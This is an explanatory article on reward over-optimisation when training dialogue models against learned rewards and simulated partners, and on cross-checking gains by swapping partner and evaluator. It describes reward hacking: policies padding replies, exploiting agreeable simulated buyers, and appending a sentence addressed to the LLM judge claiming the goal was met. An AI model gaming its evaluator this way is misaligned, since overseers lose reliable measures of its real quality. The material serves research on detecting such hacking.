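# Testing for reward over-optimisation by swapping the conversation partner and the evaluator

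## Training a model against a learned reward and a simulated partner

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes text, an evaluator gives it a numerical score, and an update to the model's parameters makes text like the high-scoring attempts more likely. If the task is a conversation, the model also needs a partner, and developers often use a second language model for this. The trained model may then learn to score well with that particular evaluator and partner without getting better at conversation. Researchers call it over-optimisation when training continues past the point where a higher score brings higher quality. One test for it is to replace the partner, the evaluator or both after training, ending with human raters as the evaluator, and measure how much of the improvement remains.

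### One pass through the loop

Suppose Ana is selling a used bicycle and wants at least 180 dollars for it. Ben is looking for one and will pay up to 200, but would like to pay much less. Neither knows the other's limit. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built the role-play environment *SOTOPIA* from situations like this one. Each episode begins with a scenario and gives each participant a character and a private social goal. Either participant may be a language model or a person.

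The model in training plays Ana. It is the policy, a rule that takes the conversation so far and Ana's goal and assigns a probability to every possible next utterance. The other participant is the partner, here a second language model instructed to play Ben. A partner that plays the human user of an AI assistant is called a user simulator. Training updates the policy's parameters and keeps the partner's frozen.

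Ana speaks, Ben replies, both utterances join the history, and the conversation continues until they settle or reach a turn limit. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit at five exchanges, enough to cover 91% of the conversations in a large collection of real chats. It treats the user as the environment's transition function, so the user's reaction determines which situation the policy faces next. For the same reason, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), classes user simulators as "text world models", alongside models that predict which webpage will follow a click. If Ben never walks away, the policy gets no practice in responding to a buyer who does.

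The evaluator then reads the transcript and returns a score, such as 6 out of 10 for how close Ana came to her goal. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reviews some projects that score the whole conversation once and others that score every turn.

### Where the score comes from

Two kinds of model commonly serve as evaluator. A reward model learns to score from examples of judgement. In the usual recipe, which Lambert (2025) sets out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people or models compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developer takes a language model, replaces its text output with a single number, and adjusts it until the numbers agree with the marks. If the two answers get scores a and b, the model's predicted probability that a judge prefers the first is

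P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

A lead of one point therefore means a 73% chance of being preferred. Training minimises −log P for the answer that won, averaged over all comparisons. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing, and a reward of 3.2 means nothing by itself. If the examples are numerical ratings, the developer can fit the model to them directly by minimising squared error.

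An LLM judge needs no such fitting, because it is an ordinary language model with a prompt that describes the job. Lambert reprints an influential prompt, written for a benchmark of chat assistants, with instructions to compare two answers impartially and disregard their order, their length and the assistants' names. Each of these instructions guards against a known source of error, but the judge may not follow them. Its standards come partly from the prompt and partly from its own training. Lambert notes that several studies found language models to be inconsistent evaluators that prefer their own answers to those of other models.

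A rubric is a written list of criteria that an evaluator applies to produce scores. Lambert gives an example for a museum-exhibit request that combines rules anyone could check (the answer names exactly five artefacts) with principles that require taste (the language is engaging). SOTOPIA's rubric has seven dimensions: believability, relationship, knowledge, keeping secrets, social rules, material benefits and goal completion. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4's ratings on such dimensions as a training signal in *SOTOPIA-π*.

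Developers can also combine these methods by having an LLM judge apply a rubric to a few thousand transcripts and then training a reward model on the results. The reward model is quick to run, but it learns to repeat the judge's consistent errors.

### From scores to a changed policy

Reinforcement learning works badly when the model cannot yet hold the conversation, so training often starts with behaviour cloning. The policy trains on transcripts of a stronger speaker and learns to assign high probability to what that speaker said next. This stage does not use a score. In *SOTOPIA-RL*, for example, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) cloned conversations that GPT-4o had held with itself before they began reinforcement learning.

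For the reinforcement step, many projects use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. Suppose Ben has just offered 150 dollars. The policy generates four replies to this offer, and the evaluator scores them 5, 5, 7 and 7. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 1. GRPO subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the replies' "advantages" of −1, −1, +1 and +1. The update makes the last two replies more probable there and the first two less probable, and a cap limits how much any one update can gain by moving a probability further. Real groups are larger, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question.

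Every word in a reply receives the same advantage, so if a reply got its 7 for one good question but also contained a needless paragraph, the update reinforces both. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the scores. Had they been 7.0, 7.0, 7.1 and 7.1, the advantages would again have been −1, −1, +1 and +1. A preference worth a tenth of a point can therefore change the policy as much as a real difference in quality, provided the replies are otherwise about equal. Lambert mentions a proposal to drop the division because of the weight it gives to groups with little variation, though this would weaken the signal from hard problems where only a few attempts succeed.

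Developers usually restrain this with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The divergence is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all possible replies, where p is a reply's probability under the current policy and q is its probability under the starting model. If the starting model held firm on price half the time and conceded half the time, and the policy now holds firm 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37. Identical behaviour gives zero. Since nobody can list every possible reply, programs estimate the sum from replies that the policy produces. The training objective subtracts the divergence, times a small coefficient (0.04 in DeepSeekMath), from the reward. The penalty is largest where the policy often gives replies that the starting model would almost never have given. It does not depend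 on whether the new behaviour is good, so a policy that learned to bargain and one that learned to ramble could receive the same penalty.

### Why models fill both roles

The first reason to use a learned reward and a simulated partner is price. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a human preference judgement costs a dollar or more and one from a frontier model costs less than a cent. Shao and colleagues used about 144,000 questions, so scoring 64 answers to each would take about 9.2 million judgements per pass. At Lambert's prices, that would cost over $9 million with human judges and less than about $92,000 with a model. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of dialogue models that must stay in character, takes every reward from an LLM judge, so training can scale without human annotation. Speed also matters, because the next update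 has to wait for the scores. Simulation is also safer because, as Suh and colleagues point out, it spares people from talking to half-trained models.

The other large advantage of a simulated partner is repeatability. Human conversations are costly to collect and difficult to reproduce, as Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) note in *MIMESIS*, a Meta project that builds user simulators. With a frozen partner, researchers can test two versions of a policy under the same conditions, so a difference in score is easier to trace to the policy.

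The consistency of model feedback also creates a problem. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human feedback has high noise and low bias, while feedback from models is "low-noise and high-bias". Human errors mostly cancel out over thousands of comparisons. A model tends to repeat its mistakes on the same kind of text, so the model being trained can learn them.

### What the policy can fit besides the task

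Phan and colleagues write the training objective as the average reward over scenarios from a training set and over the conversations that the policy and a frozen simulator produce in them. The evaluator, the simulator and the set of scenarios are all fixed, and the policy may raise the average by adapting to any of them.

A model adapts to its evaluator by producing whatever the evaluator overrates. Suh and colleagues expected this to happen in their own experiment. They trained with two LLM judges and used three different ones for the main automated evaluation, because an assistant can overfit to the biases of the judge it trained against.

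The main problem with simulated partners is that they are too easy to deal with. Training makes assistant models helpful and explicit, and they stay that way when asked to play a customer. Phan and colleagues tested this by running the same agent on a benchmark where it must complete tasks while talking to a user. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with real users and between 82.4% and 84.4% of the time with three frontier models in the user's role, so changing the partner alone added about 20 points. Simulated users can also lower the success rate. With two smaller models that had not been tuned as assistants, it was about 15 points below the rate with real users. Suh and colleagues add that role-playing models are predictable, so the policy practises on only a narrow range of the conversations that people would actually have.

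If every buyer in the training scenarios had a limit near 200 dollars, a policy could learn to hold out for 200 whatever the buyer said. How much a policy overfits in this way seems to depend on the stage of training. Lambert describes a study by Chu and colleagues (2025) of a street-navigation task in which the training instructions used compass directions and the test used left and right. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the unfamiliar rule from 80.8% to 91.8%. Supervised imitation, the method behind behaviour cloning, cut it from 80.8% to 1.3%. This offers only limited reassurance about the reinforcement stage, because each step in a navigation task is right or wrong, while a bicycle sale has many acceptable endings.

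### Three ways to sell a bicycle

In the example of Ana and Ben, the policy concedes at 170 dollars before reinforcement learning, ten dollars short of Ana's goal, and the evaluator scores the conversation 6. After training, the score is 8. At least three changes could explain the increase, and in a real run they would probably occur together.

In the first, Ana has started asking questions. She learns that Ben rides home from late shifts, offers to include a pair of lamps she no longer needs, and sells at 190. She beats her target, and Ben pays less than his limit for a bicycle he can ride at night.

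In the second, the bicycle still sells for 170. Ana's replies have grown from 30 words to 80. She recounts the bicycle's history, thanks Ben for his patience and explains how carefully she has weighed his offer. The evaluator gives longer replies higher marks, so the score rises although the sale has not improved.

In the third transcript, Ana says her price is 200 and repeats it without giving a reason. The model playing Ben was built to be agreeable and accepts at her third refusal. The evaluator's score of 8 is correct, because Ana did get her price. But a person with another bicycle to look at that afternoon would have left after the second refusal.

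## How optimising a proxy reward goes wrong

In all three versions of the bicycle sale the evaluator's score rose from 6 to 8, but only in the first had Ana become a better negotiator. The score is a proxy reward, which training maximises in place of the target value, the quality the developer wants. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. This became Goodhart's law, usually quoted in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

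### The four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, building on an earlier list by Garrabrant. Several of these mechanisms often operate at once.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest. A score is quality plus some error, so choosing the highest scores also means choosing the luckiest errors. If the policy writes a hundred replies to Ben and the evaluator gives one of them a 9, that reply is probably good, but not as good as a 9. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the size of the effect. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, and the error averages zero. A reply that scores s points above average is then, on average, better than average by

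s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If the error has a third of the variance of quality, a reply that scores 4 points above average is only about 3 points better in quality. Regressional Goodhart makes gains smaller than they look whenever the measure is inexact, but it cannot turn them into losses. The fraction of the gain that is real is always positive, so a higher score still means higher expected quality.

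In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the policy beyond the range where the old relationship between score and quality holds. For example, a reward model may have learned from replies of 20 to 60 words, among which the longer ones were better, while the policy now writes 300 words. Manheim and Garrabrant give two ways this can happen. The learned rule may have been an approximation that was good enough only within the observed range, or the relationship itself may change beyond some point, as when a buyer stops reading. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

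In causal Goodhart, the scored feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative replies tend to be long, so the reward model gives longer replies higher scores, and the policy learns to raise its score by padding. This can happen without extreme replies, since padding one from 30 words to 50 keeps it well within the familiar range of lengths but adds no information.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own aims. For example, a policy might end its turn with a sentence meant for the LLM judge, saying that Ana has fully achieved her goal. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect", named after a story about colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed cobras. Reinforcement learning has the same structure, since the developer rewards the policy for its score and the policy may find an unforeseen way to raise it. Gao and colleagues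 use the term more narrowly, for a policy that actively manipulates the proxy. They thought their GPT-3-era models were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not apply to models that can.

### The measured curve

Finding the point where optimisation starts to do harm requires many measurements of target value, and human judgements are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced human judges with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward model. It is an early example of a gold evaluator, a stronger evaluator that does not supply the training reward and serves as the best available estimate of target value.

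The gold model first labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The team trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against one proxy at a time and scored the results with the gold model.

They did this in two ways, with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling doesn't train the policy. It generates n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the starting policy depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms throughout.

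Under both methods the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and R(d) the gold score, scaled to unit variance and set to zero for the starting policy. The formulas that fitted best were

R(d) = d(a − bd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b depend on the method, the size of the proxy and its training data. Roughly, a measures how quickly optimisation helps at first, and b measures how quickly that benefit shrinks. The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably doesn't hold very close to the start.

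Each peak lies where the derivative is zero. For best-of-n the derivative is a − 2bd, which gives

d = a/(2b), with a gold score of a²/(4b).

For reinforcement learning the derivative is a − b log d − b. Setting it to zero gives log d = a/b − 1, so

d = exp(a/b − 1), with a gold score of b × exp(a/b − 1).

(The paper labels a plot of maximum best-of-n scores with a/(2b), but that is the position of the maximum and not its height.)

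With a = 1 and b = 0.5, best-of-n peaks at d = 1 with a gain of 0.5. This is a KL divergence of 1, or choosing among about 6 answers. At d = 2, or about 147 answers, the gain is back to zero. Reinforcement learning with the same constants peaks at d = 2.72, a divergence of 7.4, with a gain of 1.36, and returns to zero at d = 7.39, a divergence of about 55. Real runs have different constants for the two methods, so these numbers can't be used to rank them. Under the formulas in general, best-of-n loses its whole gain at twice its peak distance, and reinforcement learning does so at about 2.7 times its peak distance.

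Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

They attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, since regressional Goodhart alone would not make the gold curve turn downwards. Consistent with this, b shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

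In these experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. Gao and colleagues suspect that this result is sensitive to the training settings. They also advise against using KL divergence to compare methods, because reinforcement learning diverges far more than best-of-n for the same improvement.

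A developer can also collect fresh comparisons during training and fit a new reward model to them. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, k rounds add b × d × log k to the gold score. Differentiating again shows that the peak moves to k times its old distance, so four rounds would move it from 2.72 to about 10.9 in the example. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when k gets large.

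One of their sample questions is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 from the proxy and −0.34 from the gold model. The best of 30,000 described a pothole as a structural vulnerability. It scored 0.95 from the proxy and 0.55 from the gold model, more than the sponge. Results for single questions are noisy, and the smooth curve appears only in averages. Still, anyone who knows the riddle would put the sponge first, so the gold model's ranking was also wrong. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that the experiment measures the distance between the proxy and the gold model, but not the distance between the gold model and what people want.

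### What later scaling laws changed

One way to avoid a flawed reward model is to train the policy directly on the human comparisons, as direct alignment methods do. These methods adjust the policy to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one more strongly than the starting model does. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods on summaries of Reddit posts, with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of KL constraint. They measured how often each model's summaries beat those in the dataset, with GPT-4 as the judge.

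The win rate still rose and then fell. With a loose constraint, the best model often appeared after only a quarter of one pass through the data, and further training made it worse. Correcting for length did not remove the decline. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Gao's best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d (the square root of the KL divergence), fitted about equally well, so we cannot tell from these data which of Gao's two formulas is right.

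The results on model size differ from Gao's. The smallest model began to deteriorate almost at once, while the largest showed little or no over-optimisation under one of the three methods. This may be because the policy in direct alignment is also its own reward model, so a bigger policy means a bigger reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, revised in September 2026, ask how far a policy can safely move given the amount of data behind its reward model. Gao and colleagues had varied the amount of data but found no clean law for it. The new answer is that the attainable gain grows roughly as

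√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. The reasoning treats the quality of each possible answer as a random draw from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and carry no information about the others, so the policy can at best pick the finest of those 2M. The expected maximum of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. A separate argument limits the gain to the square root of K, and whichever limit is lower applies.

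The KL budget K should grow in proportion to log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, so K can also double, but the attainable gain rises by only about 41%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the formula about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold score with noise-free labels, and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. For the smallest proxy, growth with log M fitted almost as well as growth with the square root of log M (99.0% against 99.2%), so that result is better evidence against fast growth than for the precise formula. The larger proxies favour the square root more clearly. The formula is an upper bound that levels off once K passes log M, so it does not describe the fall that Gao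 measured. Aouad and colleagues also only selected or reweighted answers written by a fixed model, and used a model's preferences as labels. The formula has yet to be tested with human preferences or actual policy training.

### Why the distribution of errors matters

The KL penalty is used in the hope that a policy kept close to its starting point cannot exploit the reward model much. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that whether this holds depends on how common very large scoring errors are. They write the proxy reward as the target value plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and light-tailed if that probability shrinks at least exponentially fast.

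Suppose the evaluator's error is heavy-tailed, and the chance that it overrates a conversation by more than t points is 1/t³. A policy could behave exactly like the starting model in 999 conversations out of 1,000 and produce one that is overrated by more than 1,000 points in the other. This raises its average reward by at least about 1 point. The starting model produces such a conversation only once in a billion, yet the KL divergence between the two is only about 0.013, because the policy so seldom departs from the starting model. If the policy instead produces an error of a million points once in a million conversations, the reward gain is the same and the divergence drops to about 0.00003. Almost any penalty on the divergence would allow this, even though the average conversation is no better than before.

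With light-tailed errors the trick fails. If the chance of an error above t is e^(−t), the same one-point gain requires a divergence of about 1, however rare and extreme the exploited conversations are. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty raises target value without limit if error and target value are independent and both light-tailed, and target value has no upper bound. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which applies.

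Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models. The score distributions looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests light-tailed errors. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that 1% of the time produced the best sequence they found would have a divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 points.

But this leaves Gao's curves unexplained, because the gold score should not fall if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are not independent, since text that a reward model greatly overrates tends to have features that people dislike. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, unlike the open ones. An LLM judge that scores from 0 to 10 cannot make an error of 1,000 points, so a bounded scale rules out the catastrophic case. But its errors can still depend on quality,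 and a judge that rewards padding can still lead a policy to write worse replies.

### What counts as reward hacking

Researchers call the exploitation of a flawed reward "reward hacking", but they differ on what the term includes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Under their definition, a proxy is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected target value.

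In their example, a robot can clean three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe in this sense, but rewarding it for the attic alone is not, because cleaning only the attic then gets more reward than cleaning the other two rooms. If randomised policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the target does or, trivially, if one of the two rewards is constant. Practically every reward model is therefore hackable. To judge a particular training run, one has to check whether target value fell between two checkpoints while proxy reward rose.

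Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, see two problems with defining hacking as a fall in target value. Optimising the negative of the target would count as hacking, although nobody would choose that reward as a proxy. The definition also gives no threshold for separating a mediocre result from a hacked one. They solve both problems by referring to a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. The proxy must correlate positively with target value in the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for this proxy has a lower target value than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which uses this definition in a proof, calls it less strict than Skalse's.

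In one of their cases, a traffic simulation, self-driving cars were trained to maximise average speed, which is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. The cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely but the cars on the ramps never arrived. In their language-model experiment, a larger reward model supplied the target value. The base policy scored 16.37. Optimisation lowered this to 9.16 without a penalty, but raised it to 16.81 with a well-chosen KL penalty and to 16.94 with a penalty that grows much faster for unusual text.

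Laidlaw and colleagues also expect the usual penalty to work less well in conversations. The penalty compares the probabilities of replies, which covers everything the policy does when it writes a single answer. Over several turns, a small change in what Ana says can lead to a very different reaction from Ben, and so to situations that rarely arose with the starting model. They would penalise the change in situations as well.

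Target value is rarely available, so two other definitions use what researchers can measure. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) define reward hacking as a policy learning to cater to the judge that trains it, which shows up as a large gap between that judge's scores and a gold judge's on unfamiliar tasks. They look at whether the two scores diverge during training rather than interpreting the size of the gap, because one judge may simply be more generous. A constant bias cannot make the gold score fall while the training score rises. They acknowledge that a gold judge whose errors change along with the policy could produce the same pattern, so they also examine the policy's answers.

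In SOTOPIA-RL, a project that trained agents to negotiate and cooperate, Yu and colleagues define reward hacking as improvement that is confined to one partner model, depends on one evaluator, or does not carry over to people. This definition, which does not mention a decline, is the basis for swapping the partner and evaluator.

A run can meet one of these definitions but not another. The scores below are invented. In this example, the gold evaluator measures target value perfectly, and its scores correlate with the training evaluator's at the start.

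| Checkpoint | Training evaluator, training partner | Gold evaluator, training partner | Training evaluator, new partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 |

The policy is already hacking at checkpoint 1 by Yu's definition, because its one-point gain disappears with a new conversation partner. Nothing else looks wrong yet, since the gap between the evaluators is still 1 point and the gold score has risen.

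At checkpoint 2 the gap has widened to 1.5 points. The gold score is at its highest and ordinary scoring noise could account for the difference, but anyone who treats a growing gap as hacking would call this hacking. At checkpoint 3 the gold score falls while the training score rises, which meets the criterion taken from Skalse. Yang and colleagues say a constant bias cannot produce this pattern. Laidlaw's definition is not met until checkpoint 4, when the gold score drops below its starting value of 5.0.

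Which definition applies first depends on the numbers. If scores with the new partner had risen along with those with the training partner, Yu's definition would have depended on the change of evaluator. On the gold evaluator, the gains over the starting model at checkpoints 1 to 4 are 1.0, 1.5, 1.0 and −0.5, so the improvement would have counted as real until checkpoint 4, when Laidlaw's definition also applies. Because both definitions compare the policy with the starting model, neither would have registered the half-point drop between checkpoints 2 and 3.

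## The cross-check, step by step

The cross-check tests for reward hacking in Yu's sense, which is a gain specific to one partner or evaluator. It requires the trained policy, a baseline, at least one partner or evaluator that was not used in training, and scenarios that were not used in training either. The baseline is usually the model as it was just before reinforcement learning. If training began with behaviour cloning, the baseline is the cloned model, because otherwise the gain would include what the policy learned by imitation.

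1. Freeze the policy and the baseline, together with their prompts and sampling settings.
2. Run both through every held-out scenario with the training partner, and again with each replacement partner.
3. Give every transcript to the training evaluator and to each replacement evaluator, without revealing which model produced it.
4. For each combination of partner and evaluator, subtract the baseline's average score from the policy's.
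5. Compare these differences across the combinations.

The sampling settings in step 1 can decide the result. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), researchers trained small models against LLM judges on problems with checkable answers. Accuracy on held-out problems did not detectably improve when the models always chose the most likely next token. With ordinary random sampling, two of the models gained 13 and 23 percentage points on the same problems, because training had made their output less random. It is sensible to test with the settings the finished model will run with. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the randomness just to get steadier scores, because this changes the behaviour under study.

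### Gains, not raw scores

Let J(policy; partner, evaluator) be the average score that the evaluator gives to the policy's conversations with that partner, taken over all held-out scenarios. With u and e for the training partner and evaluator, and u′ and e′ for the pair used in the test,

training gain = J(policy; u, e) − J(baseline; u, e)

retained gain = J(policy; u′, e′) − J(baseline; u′, e′)

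gain ratio = retained gain / training gain.

If only the evaluator changes, u′ is the same as u, and if only the partner changes, the evaluator stays the same. At checkpoint 2 of the invented run above, the training gain is 2.0 and the retained gain under the gold evaluator is 1.5, so the ratio is 0.75. At checkpoint 4, the gains are 3.0 and −0.5, so the ratio is negative.

Subtracting the baseline removes the effect of the evaluator's general severity, which can be large. In *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents*, Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to reach its goals in SOTOPIA with fewer words. Three LLM judges then scored goal completion in the same 450 saved dialogues per model.

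| Judge | Baseline | Trained policy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 4.33 | 5.61 | 1.28 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.08 | 4.19 | 1.11 |
| GLM-5.2 | 4.24 | 5.25 | 1.01 |

Kimi gave the trained policy a lower score than DeepSeek gave the baseline. Comparing DeepSeek's score before training with Kimi's score after it would therefore suggest that training did harm, although all three judges found a gain of more than a point. None of the three supplied the training signal, so these scores show how much new judges agree, not how much of a training gain survives a switch to new judges.

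The ratio is unreliable when the training gain is small. If that gain is 0.2 and its standard error is also about 0.2, the ratio could be almost anything. Reporting both gains and their uncertainty alongside the ratio is safer.

### Evaluators with different scales

A ratio of gains means little if one evaluator scores from 1 to 10 and the other from 0 to 5. The simplest fix is to convert the gains by range. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) does this for published benchmark results, so an improvement of 0.2 on a scale from 1 to 10 becomes 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 5. But an evaluator that gives nearly every conversation a 7 or an 8 uses very little of its range, and its gains will still look small after conversion.

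A standardised difference makes gains comparable between evaluators whose scores vary by different amounts. It divides the gain by the standard deviation of the scores that the same evaluator gave the baseline's conversations. A gain of 1.0 from an evaluator with a standard deviation of 2 and a gain of 0.4 from one with a standard deviation of 0.8 both come to 0.5. However, random scoring noise increases the standard deviation and so lowers the result. If noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 is added to the first evaluator's scores, their standard deviation rises to √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5, and the standardised gain drops to 0.4 although the policy is no worse. Averaging several scores of each transcript reduces this problem.

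Win rates avoid numerical scales. The evaluator reads the policy's and the baseline's transcripts of the same scenario and picks the better one, so 50% means no gain. Anand found that LLM judges disagreed far less about which systems were better when they compared answers in pairs than when they scored them singly. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so the evaluator should judge each pair in both orders. A win rate also counts a narrow win the same as a large one, so Anand does not convert win rates into points, and a tester comparing two evaluators by win rate should collect win rates from both.

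The last option is to have each evaluator rank several models, such as the baseline, some checkpoints and a few unrelated systems. Rankings don't depend on the scoring scale, but two rankings can match well overall even if one puts similar models in the wrong order. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) ranked 25 configurations of customer-service agents by an LLM judge's scores and compared the ranking with a mostly automatic check of whether each task had succeeded. The rank correlation was 0.94, but among pairs whose success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, the judge scored the worse agent higher 31% of the time. A policy and its baseline may well be that close, so a judge could rank them in the wrong order.

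### Splitting a gain into value and error

A simple model helps to interpret the retained gain after a change of evaluator. Suppose that

score = target value + shared error + evaluator-specific error,

where the training evaluator and its replacement both make the shared error, and only the training evaluator makes the specific one. Suppose also that Ana's score for selling the bicycle has risen by 1.0. Better questions account for 0.5 of this. Another 0.2 comes from a polite tone that both model evaluators overrate, and 0.3 from long replies that only the training evaluator overrates.

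| Evaluator | Value | Shared error | Specific error | Gain shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training evaluator | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| New model evaluator | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Rater free of the shared error | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The new model evaluator gives a ratio of 0.7, although only half of the gain is real.

This decomposition is an illustration, not a method of measurement. It assumes that the parts add up and that all three evaluators are meant to measure the same quality on the same scale. It also assumes that the replacement evaluator's own errors are the same for baseline and policy. Constant leniency would cancel out, but an evaluator that marks long replies down by 0.2 would show a gain of 0.5, and the tester might wrongly conclude that it was free of the shared error.

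In practice the tester sees only the last column. A retained gain of 0.7 could equally be 0.5 of value and 0.2 of shared error, or 0.7 of shared error and no value. Something close to the second case can happen. In one configuration in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, the training judge accepted 57% of held-out answers before training and 91% after, with no detectable rise in accuracy. A second judge that made the same mistakes would have confirmed the whole gain, and evidence discussed later indicates that language models do share errors.

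A human rater does not automatically belong in the last row of the table. Bodhwani and colleagues asked three people to rate how satisfying 150 customer-service conversations were. Of the conversations they rated as satisfying, 57.5% had failed the customer's task, almost the same as the 57.3% failure rate of the whole sample. The raters also agreed well with LLM judges asked the same question. A policy that had learned to sound helpful could have passed a cross-check with these raters.

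Statisticians have a more formal version of this decomposition, called generalizability theory. It splits the variation in scores into components for the systems, the test items, the judges and their interactions. As *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains, a judge's overall severity moves all scores together, while an interaction changes their order. Severity cancels out of a gain. The interaction between system and judge does not cancel, and it corresponds to evaluator-specific error. In Anand's formulas its contribution to the error variance is

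σ²(system × judge) / number of judges.

This part of the error does not depend on the number of test items, so running more scenarios cannot reduce it. Anand estimates that a test with a single judge scoring answers from 0 to 5 could not detect differences smaller than 0.40 to 1.09 points, depending on the benchmark, even with unlimited items. That estimate comes from a panel of nine judges that included a deliberately weak one, and current models did better, but it is still a good reason to use two or three replacement evaluators.

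If every judge makes the same error, the analysis includes it in the component for the systems and counts it as real quality. Adding more judges with the same fault would only make the result look more reliable. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* therefore calls for separate evidence that the scores reflect the intended quality, typically a comparison with trained human raters.

### Why a new partner is a different kind of change

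A new evaluator rescores the existing transcripts, so any change in the gain must come from the scoring. A new partner produces different conversations, in which Ben may bargain harder, reveal less or leave. This changes what both the policy and the baseline can achieve. Target value itself can change, which the error model above does not allow for. For example, the score of 8 for Ana's stubborn sale to an agreeable Ben was correct, but so is a low score when another buyer walks away.

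Gong and colleagues' results show how hard this can be to interpret. With their usual evaluation partner, an untrained copy of the same model, training raised goal completion from 4.33 to 5.61. Switching to Llama-3.1-8B, a partner from another model family, raised the trained policy's score slightly, to 5.81, and the baseline's score more, to 4.99. The gain from training therefore fell from 1.28 to 0.82, a ratio of 0.64. The policy may have adapted to partners like itself. Llama may also have been easier to deal with, so the baseline already did well and had less room to improve.

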